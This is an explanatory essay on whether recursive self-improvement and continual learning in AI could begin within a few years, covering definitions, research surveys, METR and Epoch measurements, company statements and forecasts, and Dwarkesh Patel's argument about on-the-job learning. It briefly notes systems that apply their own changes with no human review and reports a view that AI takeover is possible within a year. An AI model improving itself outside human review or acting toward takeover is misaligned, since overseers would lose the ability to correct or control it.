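# Recursive self-improvement and continual learning in AI: whether they could begin within a few years, and what could slow them

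## What recursive self-improvement and continual learning mean

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building their successors. Continual learning means that a system gains lasting knowledge or skill from experience after its main training, without losing what it knew before. Either could make AI improve much faster than it does now. Recursive self-improvement would do so by having machines do the work of AI researchers, and continual learning by letting a system get better at a job while doing it.

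Continual learning would let an AI system carry what it learns in one conversation into the next. Suppose an assistant that runs on a language model lacks this ability and files a company's invoices by date. On Monday the user tells it to file them by client, and it does so for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation and the assistant files by date again, because it wasn't designed to retain the change.

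### How a language model is made and improved

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits checkable tasks, whose results a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this kind of training with several of the past year's gains, especially in coding and mathematics.

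Then the developers freeze the weights and release the model. After that, the user's messages, any documents and the model's own replies go into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. In-context learning is when the model adapts to this text with no change to its weights, which is what happened on Monday. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It turns a model that would answer once into an agent, which acts, observes the result and acts again until it reaches a stopping point.

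AI developers produce each new model through a research cycle. Researchers test ideas, such as a better way to choose training text, in small experiments, where many fail. They use the ideas that work in a full training run, then evaluate the resulting model and use the scores to help decide what to try next. Experiment compute, the computation used to test ideas, competes for chips with training compute, the computation used to train the final model. A method that reaches the same result with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the hardware, so researchers multiply training compute by such efficiency gains and call the product effective compute.

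In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would take over steps of this cycle, and the resulting model would do those steps better in the next round. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the leading companies are close to handing over all execution of the work. Its examples are writing most of the research code, producing and filtering pretraining data, and scoring attempts in later training. Execution doesn't include choosing what to work on. The cycle now stops at release, so Monday's correction doesn't change the weights. Continual learning would extend the cycle past that point.

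Recursive self-improvement and continual learning can each happen without the other. Each model in a series could design a better successor even if its own weights stayed fixed after training, and an assistant could keep learning a firm's filing habits for years without contributing to AI research.

### From Good's argument to present usage

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

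Good concludes more than his argument supports. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, some improvement follows, but the argument does not address how large each improvement would be or how soon it would come. If each successor is much harder to design than the last, progress could become very slow. Good also assumes a machine that already surpasses people at everything, whereas the current debate is about systems that are better than people at some parts of research and worse at others.

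Later writers narrowed the idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of a "seed AI" in 2001, with requiring that the improvement expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. In the strictest version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the change is beneficial.

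These pictures of a program working on its own source code are somewhat misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which can involve AI agents, people, automated graders and computers together. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, and doesn't specify who or what is improving.

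People differ on how much autonomy recursive self-improvement requires, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" only for systems that can entirely build their own successors. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others require full autonomy. Developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, so the process is years old by the looser standard but does not yet exist by the stricter one. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* notes that no AI system can yet design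 and build its successor without significant human involvement.

The loose standard is not useful for forecasting, because AI can do much of the work without a self-improvement loop forming. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a better test. Each system must help build a next one that needs less work for an equally large advance, or that gets a larger advance from the same resources, and this must continue from one generation to the next. Anthropic's figure for November 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, does not show that this test is met, because it measures Claude's share of the coding rather than whether each Claude makes the next one easier to build.

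### Four things that share the name

Suppose that on Monday, before handing over the list, the assistant rereads it, finds two invoices under the wrong client and moves them. This improves the answer but not the model, so the gain doesn't carry over to later conversations. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces the standard loop of drafting, criticising and revising to work from 2023. It also reports that without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and that trying can make the answer worse. One study in the survey followed revisions of literary translations across nine models and seven language pairs, and found that the gains were mostly in fluency, style and terminology, with much less in faithfulness to the original.

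The assistant could instead write a new rule into its own instructions or alter the program that runs it. Such a change to the harness, the instructions and software around the model, would still be in place on Tuesday. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes several research systems of this type. One, the Darwin Gödel Machine, searches an archive of modified agent programs. Another, STOP, runs a code-improving program on that program's own code and leaves the underlying language model unchanged.

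In loops like these, it is hard to tell learning from repeated trying. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and repair skills for a simulated two-armed robot. Repairing the previous version beat rewriting from scratch in all eight controlled campaigns, but only by five to three in the comparison that also accounted for the benefit of picking the best of several attempts. A further control suggested that most of the advantage came from inheriting the earlier version, and a little from feedback on its performance. The recursion was only in the skill, since the model that wrote it kept the same weights, prompts and tools throughout.

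A third possibility is that the model generates ten thousand practice invoices, files them, scores the results and trains on the good ones, which changes its weights. Chen and colleagues find that training on self-generated data works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not. The quality of the scoring therefore limits how much the model can improve. If the model scores filing by date as correct, more practice only reinforces the mistake it made on Monday.

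Finally, AI agents could investigate why assistants lose corrections overnight, devise a training method that prevents it, test the method and build it into the next model. This is AI conducting AI research, and its gains accumulate across systems instead of within one. This is the case that fits Good's argument, though the others can contribute to such research, since an agent with a better harness may also be a better researcher.

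### How the literature sorts the claims

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes. The first is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour in deployment (393 papers, covering both revised answers and rewritten harnesses), its weights in a training phase (340), the evaluator that decides what counts as better (318) or the research process itself (139). The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how much people are involved. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the outcome and control release. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

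Nearly all the papers fall in the middle and study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed evaluator outside the system. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also modify the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. This definition is stricter than the one most companies use. It is also odd in that it would exclude a group of AI agents that designed better and better models, if people had fixed the benchmarks.

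The survey's counts need some care because one annotator classified the papers, and about one in seven of those added in a second search were off topic. Also, 74% of the collection dates from 2026, which is too recent to know what will last. The survey is a good guide to academic activity, but it covers the frontier poorly because it includes work inside the leading companies only as far as they publish it.

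*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by Duan and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, sorts AI systems by how much of their own improvement they direct. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a level 1 system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, while a level 2 system chooses how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, the system also determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At level 5, it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. At every level, the improvement must last beyond a single task and carry over to successor systems, so correcting a list of invoices, for example, does not qualify.

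The levels measure initiative, while the survey's vertical axis measures human control, and one can change without the other. A level 5 system might still wait for a person's approval before every release. The scheme also includes some continual learning as the levels rise, since a system that adapts after deployment does at least part of what Tuesday's assistant fails to do. The preprint gives no timetable and, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* points out, has not been peer reviewed.

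A rising score is not enough evidence to place a real system on such a scale. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) asks anyone who claims a better improver to compare it with the old one under similar conditions and to remove the effect of extra resources or a better starting point. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) checks published studies for some of the same things, including whether the loop changes the system that runs it or only a separate target, and whether a baseline without the loop had the same budget.

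### Continual learning and its neighbours

Several existing techniques could keep the assistant from repeating its mistake on Tuesday. None is continual learning in the full sense.

The user might keep Monday's conversation open, in which case in-context learning continues to work until the window fills up or the conversation ends. Or the harness might save a note, "file by client", in a database and fetch it on Tuesday morning. This method, called retrieval, works as long as the search finds the note and the model applies it, and it doesn't change the weights.

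The developer could also gather a few months of conversations, use them to train a new model and release it. This would change the weights, but the developer picks the material and every customer receives the same model, so the new model is unlikely to learn one firm's filing rule. In the meantime, the assistant would keep making the mistake.

A fourth technique, test-time training, comes closer to continual learning because it updates the weights during use. Chen and colleagues describe these updates as lasting for a session, so a correction made to the weights in one session can be missing from the next.

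Continual learning would mean that an assistant told once to file documents by client still does so the next day and the next month without a reminder, and can still do everything else it could do before. That last condition is hard to meet because training a model on new material can erase older abilities, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The learning doesn't have to be in the weights, because the definition only requires that the system as a whole keeps the gain. Bai and colleagues argue that a change to an outside file is also learning, and they have some evidence. Their robot skills, once frozen, succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new table layouts with no language model running, but only four of their seven tasks ever produced a skill good enough to freeze. A rule like "file by client" fits in a note, but it is much harder to write down the judgement a good clerk builds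 up over a year about which of two similarly named clients an unclear invoice belongs to. The disagreement over continual learning is mostly about cases like the clerk's.

### Two yardsticks

Arguments about the speed of AI progress lean on two measures. The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

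p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. Task length is the time a person takes, and the model may finish much sooner. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

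The tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal and an automatic grader, which suits models trained on checkable tasks. A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number per model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as covering more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a statistical model in which each AI model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the gap between the two predicts the model's score on that benchmark. This puts models on one scale even if they have no tests in common. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that OpenAI model an ECI score of 167. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.

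A single score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak, and a model can raise it by improving at just the kinds of tasks benchmarks test. Ten more points also don't correspond to any fixed amount of useful work. Neither measure captures the failure in the invoice example. Both test what a model can do from a fresh start, so an assistant that forgets every correction overnight would score no lower on either.

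### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration is the rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate. People often quote one as if it were the other, but acceleration is usually the smaller number.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with five spent writing code and analysing results and five spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers four times as fast, their five days of work shrink to one and a quarter, but the experiments still take five. The cycle now takes six and a quarter days, so it runs 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Real laboratories can do somewhat better by running experiments side by side or choosing them more carefully, until they run out of compute for experiments.

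Anthropic's figures follow the expected pattern, with a smaller gain in output than in code and a smaller one still in progress. Business Standard reports that by mid-2026 the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic itself thinks these numbers probably overstate the real gain. METR's November 2026 assessment of the company, as Salvaggio summarises it, was that benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two. The ratios between these figures mean little, because they measure different quantities in different months. Agent effort is an even less direct measure of progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, which by itself establishes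 neither an uplift nor an acceleration.

Improvements also tend to get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A low r means that a lot of extra work produces little progress. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can still speed up in calendar time, even as each step takes more work, if the amount of work grows fast enough.

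An acceleration can also be a single jump. It sustains itself only if each gain in capability leads to another at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition using elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, and multiplies them around each feedback loop. In an invented example, 1% more capability yields 0.5% more research output, and 1% more research output yields 0.8% more capability, so the product is 0.4. An initial 1% gain in capability then brings a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the gains fade out at a total of about 1.7%. With a product above one, each round would add more than the round before.

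## The view that AI will soon drive its own development

Some company leaders and forecasters expect the gains from AI-assisted research to grow with each round instead of shrinking, and think this could begin in 2027 or 2028. Their argument has four premises.

1. AI systems perform a rising share of the tasks that make up AI research.
2. The length of task they can complete keeps doubling every few months.
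3. Faster research produces more capable models.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips, data or new ideas, runs short first.

If all four hold, each model speeds up work on the next, until people contribute so little that AI is driving its own development. Unlike Good's machine, the AI only has to be good at the work that produces its successors.

### What each premise needs

Companies have published the most about the share of research that AI performs. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve finished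 models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

The share has to keep rising until it includes the work that is hardest to delegate, above all deciding which ideas are worth testing. OpenAI's staff call this skill "research taste", and some think the agents still lack it. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

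In the personal newsletter *2027*, therandomarchivist describes mixed results from TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement. Performance doubled about every three months on a measure of experiment compute, but every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. If both trends continued for two years, performance would double about eight times on the first measure and fewer than two times on the second.

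The premise about task length rests on METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has used it to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, that he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

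The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, seven doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or one working year. That would take until summer 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or until mid-2029 if it doubles every 5.5 months. Both dates are for a 50% success rate. The horizon for an 80% success rate would start lower and reach 2,000 hours later.

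Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that no horizon, however long, may be enough, and add that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, because an uplift of one means no help, and project how fast the remainder doubles. Uplift is closer to the work itself than a test score is, but it is hard to estimate reliably.

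Faster research matters only if it produces better models, not just more code and experiments. METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising about twice as fast as before is evidence that it does. OpenAI's record is less striking. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, even though its agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. The comparison is rough because the periods and the versions of the index differ, and much of the extra agent work may have come too late to affect the models in the data.

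The weakest premise is that nothing else runs short. A serious shortage of any one input would make it false. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computation or data would block further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its latest assessment, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length. Anthropic also removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version. The other three premises are supported by published trends, while this one rests on a tentative judgement about a single year.

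### What the companies have said

In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

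- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concludes from the public version of its report on Anthropic that the company has probably crossed the threshold already. She had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. METR's central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the public data alone are not enough to tell whether the rate of progress has doubled.

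Anthropic could cross the threshold without Claude building its own successors. The conditions concern the speed of progress and its cause, so a company could meet both while people still chose every research direction. Financial Express nevertheless reported the filing as a warning that Anthropic may soon reach recursive self-improvement. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration so far comes from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone.

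Anthropic's leaders have made stronger claims than those in the filing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in a September essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In May, Jack Clark gave about a 30% chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. According to therandomarchivist, Clark moved his best guess from 2028 to 2027 in October, after new results on scientific creativity and research judgement.

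Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) recounts an earlier prediction by Amodei, made in January, that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months. That prediction will soon be testable. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Those tasks are not a sample of ordinary software engineering, but the result suggests that Amodei expected the change too soon.

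OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would still work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not by itself amount to full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI adds that its reasons for building such a system do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

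OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the capabilities and risks of two new models, Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and placed Sol below that level. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released outside the company, according to passages of the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that no model in the earlier GPT-5.6 family reached "High".

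Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these ratings, a model is rated "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Fully automated AI research belongs to the next level, "Critical", so a "High" rating is evidence that a model is a very useful assistant, but not that it can run a research programme. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to make a similar comparison, and Infobae reports that 27 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In one of the tests for the rating, the models tried to shorten the training of a small language model, and Astra cut the time by an average of 43% and Sol by 15%, according to therandomarchivist.

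Google's leaders have used similar language, although the evidence is second-hand. Therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, by the same account, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed them up further over the next year. Both statements describe people and AI working together, which fits the looser definition of recursive self-improvement but not the stricter one.

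### The forecasts for 2027

The most detailed forecast of short timelines comes from the AI Futures Project. Its main milestone is now a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

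They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| What the method extends | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift as staff report it, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
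| The group's full model, limited to runs that match its reading of METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets further automation speed up progress. Its predicted date is later when it must also include a small AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 times in May.

The agreement among the methods is weaker support than it looks, because several use data from the same company and the METR assessment influenced the authors more than any other single source. If Anthropic's recent scores overstate its progress, several of the dates would shift together. For example, Mowshowitz raises the possibility that part of Anthropic's faster climb on the index came from catching up with OpenAI.

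The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI surpassing people across much of cognitive work by 2027. Observer reports that in February 2026 the group judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved the likely arrival of such AI to between 2029 and 2032. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration as large as the 1.7 times that the group now infers from METR's work. The group deserves credit for changing its mind in public, but forecasts this sensitive to a single assessment could reverse after the next one.

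Others who take the possibility seriously are less sure of the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. Without a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months on the present course.

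### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra's extrapolation gives the shortest timeline. She estimates that AI had to speed up researchers' work perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. She thinks it reasonable to expect better models to speed researchers up further, which would bring the next models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, her extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) within a year.

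A hypothetical example shows how runaway acceleration could happen within a year. Suppose the pace of progress doubles again after six months, then after three more, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. However many doublings follow, they all fit within 12 months. But if last year's doubling was a one-off jump, the next 12 months will bring only as much progress as the last 12, which was two years' worth at the old rate.

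Cotra calls the extrapolation "naive" and says it depends on compounding, which she expects by default but METR did not measure. She describes the tenfold speed-up as very uncertain.

One year of faster progress is not enough to tell which of these paths Anthropic is on. METR compared how fast scores grew before and after October 2025, which shows that growth sped up but not that it is still speeding up. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, while AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. AI's contribution may therefore have grown during the year even if the overall pace stayed the same. This could be the early stage of a feedback loop, but it could also be the result of staff still learning to use a new tool. Several more measurements of the overall pace, each higher than the last, would be much better evidence of compounding.

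### Who gains from the claim

AI companies have a commercial reason to make such claims. Anthropic made its statement in a document written for investors. OpenAI sells the kind of agent it reports to be useful, and its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are good evidence that the researchers value the agents, but they could also help OpenAI sell them.

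Commercial interest does not explain why some people hold this view. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned of the risks and said he hopes for a slowdown. The AI Futures writers want companies to pause or slow frontier development, which would do little to help sell models. A paper published on 28 September by Pachocki, Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months.

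But outside researchers still depend on the companies for much of their evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in return for the right to redact anything in the public report. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other researchers can examine the published benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

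## The view that language models lack an ability to learn that they will need

The forecasts for 2027 assume that better versions of today's models will be enough. Other researchers and commentators think these models lack something that more of the same training won't supply, though they disagree about what it is. The candidate most familiar from everyday experience is continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in two widely read essays in 2025 that this is the missing ability.

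### Patel's argument

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours building language model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might do no better at first, but his human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, while the models did not improve. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence.

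When a model's weights are fixed, a user can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having one student try to play, fail and leave, and then having the next play from written notes on what went wrong. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites them, its suggestions improve, but the next session starts from scratch. Automatic summaries preserve some of the improvement, but he describes Anthropic's Claude Code undoing an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

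Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also points to how AI companies spend their money. They pay other firms to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if AI that learns as people do is near, and that if it isn't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't near either. He defines AGI as something like AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

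Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for its next small task.

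In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also thought that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

### How well the steps hold

Learning on the job matters more in some jobs than in others. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei told Patel that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it doesn't know their code well enough. Patel answered that programming is unusual, because much of what a newcomer has to learn is already in the code. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that models need to learn on the job where nobody has written the knowledge down, which is a narrower claim than Patel's.

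The saxophone comparison has a similar limit. Playing an instrument is a physical skill, which is hard to convey in words. The comparison shows that people can't learn some skills from written notes, but it doesn't show how many of those skills an office job needs.

The argument from spending is the weakest step. Amodei says that Anthropic doesn't build practice environments to cover every skill. He compares them to early pretraining, when GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the tasks become more varied. In addition, a company that expected to have a human-like learner in two years would still want a product to sell until then, and Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, in training.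 The spending therefore shows that companies lack a human-like learner today, but it is poor evidence of when they expect to have one.

Patel made a better argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He points out that models need many attempts at a task because they learn little from each one, so the task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a coding problem, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

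The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in language equivalent to about 200 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out everything a child sees and does apart from language. Amodei adds that people inherit a partly organised brain from evolution, while a model starts from random weights. But neither point makes it easier for a model to learn when it has only a handful of attempts.

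### What slow adoption shows

Patel also cites the slow uptake of AI outside coding. He dismisses as "cope" the usual explanation that businesses take years to adopt any new technology. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI that could do a person's job would be easier to take on, since it could read a firm's files in minutes and the firm could copy one that already worked well. If such AI existed, he argues, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, but developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower.

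That figure seems too large. Patel puts knowledge workers' wages in the tens of trillions of dollars, and Amodei puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $9–10 billion, so those wages were a few thousand times the revenue of Anthropic alone. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about tenfold a year without continual learning.

Amodei gives good evidence that some of the delay isn't caused by limits in the models' ability. A developer at a large company can set up Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because their lawyers, security staff and managers must approve it. Both use the same model, so its limitations can't explain the difference. But approval delays don't explain why Patel still employs a video editor, and Amodei agrees that AGI does not yet exist.

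Patel's evidence of slow adoption also doesn't show that continual learning is the missing ability, though it does support the claim that models lack something. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites research on electrification and computerised machinery, in which a technology spread quickly once it was useful enough to be worth adopting. A model just below that point could lack continual learning, or it could equally lack reliability or skill at operating a computer. Amodei partly blamed models' computer skills, and said that scores on OSWorld, a test of those skills, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

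### Other accounts of what is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, holds the view closest to Patel's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) reports that he agreed with Patel about continual learning when they spoke in late 2025. In that interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever also discussed why people generalise better than models, a claim about how efficiently each uses data. His company's model is meant to learn from deployment. He thinks progress now depends on new research rather than scale alone, which leaves open whether the result would still be a language model.

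Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, thinks developers can extend language models. He expects a major update to the models' algorithms and, according to Transformer, thinks continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away. His statement and Sutskever's both predate most of the results of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks now.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also considers continual learning essential but wants to build a different kind of system. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to develop agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an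 agent's understanding is always approximate and needs constant updating. If so, a model with fixed weights will fall short however long its developers train it. Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His founding of Oak Lab suggests that the year's progress in language models has not changed his approach.

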